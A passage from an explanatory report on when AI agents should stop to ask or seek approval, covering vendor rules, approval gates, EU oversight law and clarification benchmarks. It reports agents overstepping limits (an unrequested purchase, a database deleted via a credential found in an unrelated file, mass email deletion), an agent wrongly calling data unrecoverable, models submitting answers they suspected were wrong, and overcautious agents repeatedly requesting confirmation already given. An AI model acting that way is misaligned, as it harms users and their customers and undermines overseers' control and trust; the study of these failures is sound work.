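OpenAI required users to watch Operator on highly sensitive sites such as banks, and it stopped working if they looked elsewhere. This keeps the user present, but they still have to spot a wrong click before it happens. When a single action can do great harm, the agent has to stop before taking it, or the service has to delay its effect.

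### How often agents do this

Four publicised incidents can't show how often such failures occur. A newspaper columnist, two company founders and a director at Meta all had an audience and a striking story. Someone who loses a folder of holiday photos may never report it, and agents that ask before buying something don't make the news. Near misses, such as the dangerous actions that Anthropic has stopped internally, are also easy to overlook.

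Larger collections help identify kinds of failure, but they don't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues analysed 695 incidents from two public databases. They compared 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from one database against 16 from the other, and only six appeared in both. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents in the databases alone.

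Wang and colleagues found that reports rarely document approval requirements consistently enough to compare those requirements. A report that an agent deleted a database may therefore not reveal whether the user had turned prompts off, approved the command without reading it, or never received a prompt.

Like these databases, a study of 290 reports of file damage counts failures but not the tasks that went well. One hundred reported deletions would mean a rate of one in 1,000 if agents carried out 100,000 comparable tasks, but one in a million if they carried out 100 million. To estimate the rate, researchers would need logs from a representative sample of all tasks.

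## Written rules on cost, irreversibility and scope

OpenAI's rules required Operator to confirm purchases, but it bought eggs without asking. A rule can also fail when the agent follows it, because it covers the wrong actions or leaves the difficult decision to the agent's judgement. Developers put rules about when to stop in training documents, which describe how to weigh a situation, and in the harness, as fixed conditions.

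### Guidance for the model's judgement

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a long description of the values and behaviour it wants from them. The constitution generally favours good judgement over strict rules, arguing that rules often fail to anticipate the situation at hand. It favours firm rules where errors would be serious enough that predictability matters more. It therefore sets no spending limit and has no list of commands that need approval.

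Claude should ask for clarification when an instruction is genuinely ambiguous, and should read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. If it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. It should raise concerns before it starts a task, much as a surgeon with doubts should decline an operation rather than stop halfway. On long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste hours, it should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make choices that people can see and reverse. The best time to pause is just before a destructive action.

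Askell and Carlsmith also hold unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. They consider a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. By that standard, buying eggs for someone who asked only for a price is worse than buying the wrong eggs for someone who ordered some. But the constitution's objection to severe or irreversible harm applies even when a user has asked for the action.

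The written rules list several factors for weighing a possible harm, including its probability, its severity, whether anyone can reverse it and how many people it affects. These correspond to p and L in the earlier formula. Nothing on the list corresponds to r, the chance that the person asked will notice the problem.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world (*Our approach to the Model Spec*). In the October 2025 version of the spec, it presented controlling side effects and staying within bounds as a way to limit the damage from a model's own errors (OpenAI, 2025). Agents were to work within a scope agreed with the user. An agent asked to find a good babysitter, for example, was not to contact candidates or their references without approval.

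OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). A new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). That could spare users some questions, since an agent that remembers a traveller's dislike of early flights needn't ask about a 6:30 a.m. flight. The agent could also act on a preference the traveller has since dropped.

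*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. Its main new criticism is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Easy examples have some use, since agents evidently get some easy cases wrong, but they can't show where the boundary between asking and proceeding lies.

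### Confirmation rules for buying and browsing

Companies usually give agents that browse and shop a shorter list of actions to confirm. In December 2025, Google described its rules for the agent in Chrome. The agent asks before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as banking or medical ones, and before it signs in with a saved password. Before it completes a purchase or payment or sends a message, it either asks permission or leaves the last step to the user. Ordinary software checks sites against a list of sensitive ones, so this check doesn't depend on the model recognising them.

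OpenAI leaves more of the choice to users of dots, its always-on agents. According to *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot can do on its own. They can set preferences through Custom Rules, and the system runs a separate check before a dot acts.

A rule that the agent must ask before every purchase is easy to state, and the agent can follow it without estimating p and L. However, the user then gets a prompt for a $3 carton of milk as well as for a $3,000 laptop. It can also be unclear what counts as a purchase. Starting a free trial costs nothing that day, but it may commit the user to $20 a month from the following month. The rule would cover such a trial if it applied to binding commitments rather than only to payments.

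### Rules fixed in software

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a system in which coding agents help scientists build and run workflows, which are long chains of computing jobs, on shared computers. Studio fixes its approval rules by where the agent writes and what it does:

- The agent can read logs, documentation and the state of a run without asking.
- It can edit files inside the user's workflow and data directories without asking.
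- It must ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory.
- It must ask before it submits a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

The third rule protects the others, because an agent that could freely edit its own configuration, or the file that sets up the user's command line, could change what it is allowed to do.

The rules use location instead of judgement to determine scope, which works imperfectly. For example, the agent can overwrite the only copy of a scientist's measurements without asking if that copy is in the data directory. The submission rule seems better chosen, because submissions use shared machines and are rare enough for someone to read each request.

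In one case, an agent reconstructed images of the black hole in the galaxy M87. After two runs failed, the agent found the cause, rebuilt some missing software with the user's approval and started a third run, which finished all 55 jobs less than an hour after the first failure. This shows that the agent could do useful work under the approval rules. Thareja and colleagues did not measure whether the prompts stopped anything harmful, and most users so far have been Studio's own developers and their collaborators.

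*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a more general design, an approval gate. The harness first blocks any action that matches a "deny" rule. It then lets through actions on an "allow" list and sends everything else to a person. The designer sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they would do.

The most important choice is how to treat actions that match no rule. Under an approval gate, the web request that deleted PocketOS's database would have waited for a person's approval even if no rule marked it as dangerous, unless the designer had allowed web requests in general. The drawback is that people get many prompts about harmless actions that nobody has yet added to the list of allowed actions. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

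### A written instruction compared with an enforced check

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested whether it matters where a rule is kept. They wrote 120 simulated requests in personnel management and computer operations, each missing a required detail, a confirmed fact or an approval, and 24 similar requests in which the user had supplied what was needed. They ran each model without a rule about pausing, then with such a rule in its instructions, and then with checks in the harness.

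The harness checked that the required fields were filled in and that an earlier step had worked, retrying the second check up to five times at half-second intervals. For binding commitments, a second model assessed from the conversation whether the user had authorised the action. It was not given the agent's reasoning, so a mistaken or manipulated agent could not use that reasoning to influence the decision.

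In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous requests where the agent stopped, and the second is the share of authorised requests it carried out.

| Model | No rule | Rule in the instructions | Checks in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
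| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

With the written rule, GPT-4o carried out one of the 24 authorised requests and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same rule improved GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro on both measures, so a developer can't predict the effect of an instruction without testing it on the model in use. The harness checks gave much more uniform results, although Llama carried out fewer authorised requests with them than without.

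Newer models may follow written rules better than these did. The test also favours the checks, because the hazardous requests contained exactly the three kinds of gap that the checks are designed to detect. There were only 24 authorised requests, so each one changes the second figure by about four points.

### Hard cases for each trigger

Sending an email costs nothing, so a spending limit never catches it, and nobody can reliably recall a sent email. A rule to ask before every irreversible action would therefore cover every email, and most of the prompts would be wasted. Suppose an agent is confirming a lunch, with a 2% chance that the message is wrong and a $5 loss if it is. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves 9 cents on average, much less than the $1 cost of the interruption. If the agent is instead sending a salary list, with a 0.1% chance of a wrong address and a $50,000 loss,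 the same reviewer saves $45 on average. Both emails are equally irreversible, so the rule also needs some sign of impact, such as an attachment or a recipient outside the company. A harness could also hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that it can still be cancelled.

An agent with a $50 limit per purchase can place thirty $40 orders and spend $1,200 without asking. Huang and Zhou recommend layers of containment, including budget caps, for actions that are safe individually but dangerous together. A running limit of $200 would allow five of the orders and stop the sixth. The designer still has to choose when the total resets, because a $200 limit that resets daily allows $6,000 over 30 days. Other kinds of damage also add up. A cap of 20 deletions would have stopped OpenClaw early in Yue's inbox, although each deletion was minor.

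**A deletion with a backup.** Whether someone can undo a deletion depends on facts outside the command, and both agents and people get those facts wrong. Replit's agent said the data was unrecoverable, but rollback worked. At PocketOS, the backups that Crane could see disappeared along with the volume. A sensible rule would treat a deletion as irreversible until the harness has found a recent backup stored elsewhere. Even then, restoring a midnight backup at five in the afternoon loses 17 hours of bookings. The harness can often avoid the question by making a copy first or moving the files to a holding area. This works for a folder, but less well for a database too large to copy quickly.

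A harmless action can still fall outside the task. An agent that fixes three extra bugs may do it well, spend nothing and make changes that anyone can reverse. But the owner has to review code they didn't ask for, and may have had a reason to leave one of the bugs alone. Rules on cost and irreversibility don't cover this case, and Studio's location rule wouldn't either if all the files were in the same project. The constitution's advice to mention the other bugs works well here because the agent can do so at the end without interrupting anyone.

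Some steps outside the task matter mainly because of what they let the agent do next. Before Cursor's agent deleted the PocketOS database, it searched an unrelated file and found a token. Reading a file changes nothing, and most approval rules, including Studio's, let agents read freely. Asking for approval to read each file would be too disruptive in a large project. It is more practical to keep passwords and tokens where the agent can't read them, or to make the agent ask before it uses a credential that nobody gave it for the task.

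An action unlike anything the agent has done before can pass the tests for cost, irreversibility and scope, and only a rule triggered by novelty would catch it.

### Who should set the thresholds

A model's developer sees failures across many customers but doesn't know that one company's "test" database contains live bookings. An organisation knows its systems and legal duties, and the user knows what they want today and how busy they are.

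Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that the people who deploy an agent should decide what counts as high impact and attach the rule to particular tools. A model can misclassify what is sensitive, and someone can manipulate it into treating a risky action as routine. Their proposal suits a payroll system with a dozen operations. They concede that with hundreds of varied services, writing the rules becomes a governance problem that needs people with more authority than the engineers.

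Under Anthropic's constitution, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them further within the limits the business allows. OpenAI similarly sets outer limits, according to Newsroom America, while developers direct their applications within them and users direct the work. Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude should be warier of instructions that loosen its behaviour than of those that make it more cautious.

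For spending, this means anyone can tighten a threshold but can loosen it only as far as the layer above permits. If a company requires approval above $500, an employee can lower the threshold to $50 but can't raise it to $1,000. This seems right, mainly because the user isn't always the person who gets hurt. The customers waiting for their rental cars had no say in how PocketOS configured its agent. The agent should not be able to change any of the settings, which is why Studio guards its configuration files.

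Thresholds should also change with experience. Thareja and colleagues say they would let agents resubmit repaired workflows unattended only with evidence that agents can do this reliably without correction. Studio records whether each failed run succeeded after the agent's help and asks the user whether the suggestion fixed it. The team had not yet collected any answers when it described the system.

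### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a rule on human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. It normally doesn't apply to an agent that orders groceries or edits code, but it probably applies to one that ranks job applications.

Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

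Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. Its closest requirement is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some policing, migration, border control and asylum uses.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028.

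A stop button is little help against an agent that can erase a database in nine seconds. To make oversight effective, a provider would probably have to hold the most dangerous actions for approval or make them reversible, although the text requires neither. A prompt before every action might not be enough either, because overseers could approve everything unread, which is the automation bias that the article warns about.

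### Whether to require approval for everything

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue that too many permission prompts make people less safe. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex needs permission for anything outside its sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, including ordinary network requests and simple scripts. Frustrated users switch to Full Access, a mode in which the software enforces no limits.

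An illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI includes 720 that would have needed a person's approval. At ten seconds each, approving those 720 would take two hours, while approving all 10,000 would take almost 28. A reviewer would be unlikely to still be reading carefully by the end of 28 hours.

An employer that wants people to approve every action could remove the Full Access option that OpenAI offers, so that people can't use it to avoid prompts. Studio does much the same by keeping its submission prompt when users turn others off. But people can still fail to read a prompt they can't turn off. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, students grew careless about unchanging warnings even with course credit at stake.

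The better argument for requiring approval of every action is that whoever writes a list of exempt actions in advance will miss something. Universal approval at least puts the unforeseen action in front of a person. An approval gate with a narrow allow list does too, without burying that action among thousands of requests to list files.

A recorded approval also shows who authorised an action and is therefore responsible for it. But if that person had 700 other requests to answer the same day, the record mostly determines who gets the blame. Requiring approval every time makes more sense for actions that are rare and important, such as large payments or Studio's submissions. A scientist who submits four workflows a day can read each approval prompt.

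## Tests of whether agents ask the right question in time

A scientist who reads every submission prompt can stop an agent from running the wrong workflow, but the agent doesn't learn from the prompt which workflow the scientist wanted. To find out, it has to notice that it is missing information and ask for it. In 2026 several research groups tested this by removing information from tasks and recording whether the agent asked for it.

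### Gaps that appear only during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, April 2026) adapts 300 tasks from two older tests. Half are repairs and additions to real software projects, and half are questions that the agent answers by querying a database. Human annotators removed information from every task or made it vaguer, leaving 1,131 gaps, called blockers, usually three to five per task.

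About 42% of the blockers are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" without a cutoff in seconds. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East, a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, as when someone requests statistics about northern California schools but names schools in southern California.

The annotators rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without asking, and if at least one model came close to 90% once it had all the missing information.

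Few of these gaps are visible in the request itself. The word "quick" seems clear until the agent looks in the database and finds no definition of it. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could only read the request and ask questions. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would therefore miss most of what it needed to know.

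The agent questions a simulated human. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the task's list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the exact missing information. Any other question, including one that is too broad, gets the reply "irrelevant question". A question that touches on several blockers gets an answer to only one. These strict rules make runs comparable, though a real colleague would usually be more helpful.

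### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two fractions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would let an agent get a respectable score by asking about everything.

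Ask-F1 treats unnecessary questions and missed blockers as equally bad, but they rarely are. Suppose a task has four blockers. One agent asks two questions, and each resolves a different blocker. Another asks eight, four of which resolve the four blockers. Both get an Ask-F1 of 67%, but only the second agent can finish the task, because HiL-Bench tasks require every blocker to be resolved. If each question takes up $1 of someone's time and the finished task is worth $100, the second agent is far better. Ask-F1 doesn't account for either amount, so it is most useful alongside the share of tasks that the agent completes.

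### What the models missed

Each model tried every task three times. The table gives the share of tasks each model solved at least once, first with complete information and then when it had to ask for what was missing.

| Model | Database, complete | Database, must ask | Ask-F1 | Coding, complete | Coding, must ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
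| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

All-or-nothing scoring accounts for much of the size of these large drops. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, it finds all four only 14% of the time, and at least once in three tries 36% of the time, which is close to Claude's 39.3% on database tasks. The same calculation for coding, where Claude found 35% of the blockers, gives about 4%, below the 9.4% it actually solved. Claude noticed most of the gaps in the database tasks but still failed most of the tasks. All-or-nothing scoring suits a bank transfer, where one wrong detail makes the result useless, better than it suits a report, which may still be useful with three of four details right.

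The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked between 1.0 and 1.8 questions per task, so they could seldom have succeeded, because each question resolves at most one blocker and nearly every task has at least three. More than half of the questions they did ask were on target, but they usually failed by acting on a false belief without checking it. In one case, GPT-5.4 was told that the column "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but used it in its query anyway.

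Gemini had the opposite problem on database tasks. It asked 6.6 questions per task, and only 36% of them addressed a blocker. Claude explored for much longer than the others, using up to five times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and often noticed that it was stuck.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that Claude detects uncertainty but doesn't act on it. They used a language model to sort the failures by type, including one for cases where the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. When Claude couldn't ask questions, it submitted an answer it had reason to think was wrong in 9 of 20 such failures, a much higher share than the other models. When the models could ask, which is the condition that matters most for judging whether agents ask well, Claude submitted such an answer in 8 of 20 and GPT-5.3-Codex in 12 of 34, a very small difference given so few cases.

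Newer models do better on the coding tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 32% of them when it had to ask, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, and found 55% of the coding blockers, about twice the earlier share. It solved 27% of the database tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 improved to 15% on coding and stayed at 39% on databases. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these scores probably understate what current agents can do.

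### The rule that nobody mentioned

An agent in HiL-Bench gets a wrong result if it fails to fill any gap in its information, but some gaps don't obstruct an agent at all. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) compares three kinds of missing information: the goal, the context (such as which files or data to use) and the constraints on what the agent may do.

The test has seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version is complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, context or constraints are vague or missing. In the complete version of one task, the agent is told to count the lines in a file. In the version with a vague goal, it is asked for a "suitable summary" of the file, and in the version with no goal, it is told only where the file is. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

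Huang and colleagues checked separately whether the agent completed the intended task and whether it followed the intended constraints, including any they had removed from its instructions. The last column of the table shows how often the agent asked for information or permission.

| What was unclear | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | not compared |
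| Goal, vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal, missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context, vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context, missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraints, vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

Averaged over the vague and missing versions, an unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0 points.

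An agent without a goal notices the problem almost at once, because it doesn't know what to produce, and an agent without the right file notices when it needs the file. But an agent that has never heard of a prohibition gets no such signal. It can schedule a prohibited meeting, for example, without any step failing. Under the value-of-information rule, this agent has no reason to ask, because it doesn't expect any answer to change what it does.

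Nobody replied to the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what replies would have achieved. For each run in which the agent asked, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. This raised the share of runs that were both complete and compliant by 24.1 points when the goal was missing and by 3.2 points when constraints were missing.

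The difference comes almost entirely from how often the agents asked. When they did ask, the substitution recovered a success in 76% of runs with a missing goal and 65% of runs with missing constraints. But they asked in only 4.9% of the runs with missing constraints, so the substitution recovered a success in only 3.2% of those runs overall (65% of 4.9%).

Even that small gain is probably an overestimate, because the method assumes that one reply restores everything the instructions left out. An agent that asks which time zone to use will probably get an answer, but the user may not think to add that some files are off limits.

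The 0% in the table's last row is weak evidence that the agents were careless. In Huang and colleagues' example scheduling task, the complete version forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints drops the ban and encourages the agent to use any validation material "that appears useful". The tool's description also no longer mentions that the packet contains credentials. A new employee with those instructions would probably open the packet too.

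The version with vague constraints is a better test of judgement because the request still forbids clearly secret material. In that version, the agents complied in 46.6% of runs and asked in 5.8%. However, its tool descriptions also misleadingly presented the forbidden profile as something the agent needed for its final submission.

For constraints, then, clear rules, restricted access and allow lists are safer than counting on the agent to ask.

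Vague instructions can also be worse than missing ones. The agents asked less than half as often about a vague goal as about a missing one, presumably because they could pick a plausible reading and proceed. In the estimates with replies, they succeeded more often when the goal was missing (36.6%) than when it was vague (31.6%).

The harness had a large effect on how often the same model asked. Across the six unclear versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in a harness called NullClaw and in 3.0% in OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails. Developers may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often without changing its model.

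### How long an answer stays useful

Even the right question is little use if the agent asks it after doing the work on a wrong assumption. In an experiment published in May, Gulati and colleagues measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They took 84 task variants with information missing and supplied it partway through, in a message beginning with words such as "By the way". The agents couldn't ask questions, so the researchers could measure the effect of timing separately from the agents' skill at noticing gaps.

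The researchers first counted how many actions each model took on the same task with complete instructions. They then sent the message with the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number of actions. The table shows the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas is a benchmark of short tasks with software tools. SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repairs, and HiL-Bench took its coding tasks from it.

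| Missing information | From the start | Never | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraints | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

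On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did nearly as well as those that knew it from the start. These tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second one. Most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone by 30%, and there was none from 70% onwards. The results cover 18 combinations of model and task, of which 14 succeeded when the goal came at 10% and 9 when it came at 30%.

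Information about inputs, such as which database table to use, lost its value more gradually. It helped less at the start, but some of the benefit remained at the halfway point.

Gulati and colleagues explain the difference by how much of the work depends on the missing fact. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models assumed JSON, a programmers' format. When they learned early that the user wanted CSV, a plain table, they produced it from the start. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built their work around JSON and had to throw away three to five actions. By contrast, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by searching the database, and a late answer may still keep the agent from using the wrong table in the last step.

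They turn this into a limit on what an answer can be worth:

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of actions so far that depend on it)

The limit depends on the agent being unable to undo those actions. That fits a sent email better than code, which the agent can rewrite. On SWE-Bench Pro, goal information that arrived 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71, about two-thirds of the gain from having it at the start. The benchmark tests only the finished code, so earlier versions don't affect the score.

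This also contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than if it had never asked. On SWE-Bench Pro, supplying constraints at 90% raised the success rate from 0.56 to 0.68, and late information about goals and inputs also helped. On MCP-Atlas, late goal information made no real difference. Excluding one comparison with only five cases, the largest drop below the baseline was for inputs at 90%, from 0.33 to 0.25, or about two successes out of 28. The data support asking early, but they don't justify withholding a question because it is late.

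A late answer does mean more wasted work. On a third benchmark, which simulates office jobs, none of the actions before the message were superfluous when the information came at 10%. When it came at 90%, 21.7% of them were actions that the agent hadn't taken with complete instructions. (Success rates on that benchmark are less informative about timing, because the models solved at most 29% of the tasks in any category even when they knew everything.)

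In HiL-Bench, an agent that could ask questions only before it explored missed most of the gaps. These results don't necessarily conflict with that, because the two tests mostly concern different information. An agent can usually tell from the request that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has to look at the data to learn that "quick" has no definition. It should therefore ask about the goal immediately, then read files and tables without changing anything, and ask its remaining questions before it starts to build. The reading takes up some of the time in which an answer is useful, but it commits the agent to very little.

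### How often agents ask, and when

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask in 100 sessions each on the simulated office jobs. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the MCP-Atlas results carry over to office work, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked much too late for questions about the goal.

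The paper calls these sessions unscripted, but the instructions told the models that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it. Gemini failed to follow this instruction 100 times. The label "over-clarifier" for GPT-5.2 is also odd. Every task had something missing, so a model that asks in half of the sessions may be asking too little. GPT-5.2 completed fewer sessions than Claude (3% compared with 11%), but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to its questions.

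Agents seem to ask even less without any hint. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, the study collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and one such agent, and compared 203 first attempts at a question with the final wording. In 176 pairs, the researcher had added something, most often the scope (such as a period or place) or a precise technical term.

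The team then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions and gave the edited questions to three agents. Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and wrote the report anyway. In three of the four conditions, those reports lost more quality than the ones where the agent noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the gap mainly when the question is very unclear, which is when a guess is most likely to be wrong.

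The citations in the reports remained as accurate as before, so a reader who checked them might not realise that the report answers a broader question than the one they had in mind. Someone who asked for a report because they don't know the subject may never notice this mistake, whereas a traveller soon notices a ticket for the wrong day.

### Training agents to ask

If asking is a skill that ordinary training neglects, developers can reward it directly. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from a numerical reward. Each question that addressed a blocker added 0.3 to the reward, and each question that was irrelevant or repeated a resolved one subtracted 0.1. At the end of each attempt, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found.

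These numbers imply a threshold much like LookOut's. In a task with four blockers, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, for a total of 0.55, while a miss loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%, which is a low threshold. If a miss lost 1 point instead, the threshold would rise to about 65%, which might suit an agent that works for a busy surgeon.

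After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more precisely, found more blockers and solved more of the 30 tasks held back for testing. A model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking in coding tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve itself. But every task in HiL-Bench has blockers, so the model may simply have learned that something is always missing and that the simulated human rewards narrow questions. That lesson would carry over between the two kinds of task just as well. Telling the two explanations apart would require tasks with nothing missing.

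*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) did include clear requests. Its method, CIGAsk, has one reward for when to ask and another for how. Under the reward for when to ask, the model gains 0.3 if it asks about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

The second reward measures how much the user's reply helped. A separate copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it:

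information gain = log(probability with the reply) − log(probability without it)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, which the method multiplies by 0.3. In one example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, a tax figure that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asks for more context, which earns little reward because the user only repeats the request. The trained model earns much more by asking which period the user means, because the user replies with the year.

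On a set of questions about financial tables, the 7-billion-parameter version of CIGAsk scored 0.795 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the same model never asked anything and scored 0.581. Without the reward for when to ask, CIGAsk asked about only 17% of the ambiguous requests, and without the reward for information gain, its answers after asking were worse.

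The trained model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 requests, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones. Around three in five of its questions would be unnecessary, and that share would be higher in a workplace where people usually give clear instructions. But Li and colleagues found that the model asked for clarification on fewer than 10% of the questions in two general-knowledge tests that it hadn't trained on.

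Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tried to reduce the number of questions. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a vague bug report and questions the user before a separate coding agent starts work. They rewarded it for questions that the report doesn't already answer, that are specific to the bug, that a user could realistically answer, and that ask for information likely to help the agent. In an analysis of 700 earlier attempts, error messages ranked as the most helpful information, although the ranking was statistically uncertain.

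| Who asks the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody (complete report) | 41.6% | 0 |

The test had 250 bug reports, so CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 amounts to three bugs. The more important result is that it asked two fewer questions per bug. When the researchers left out the reward for questions that users can answer, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the bugs, hardly more than with no questions. Someone who reports a bug can paste an error message but probably doesn't know the internal state of the program's cache.

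Only 37% of CLARITI's questions were about information that was missing from the vague report and present in the complete one, about the same share as for GPT-5. Vijayvargiya and colleagues use the complete report as a stand-in for what the user knows, but a real user might know more or less than it contains.

### What simulated users leave out

In most of these experiments, a program plays the user and immediately replies with the correct information. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that nobody knows how well the training would work with noisy or human replies.

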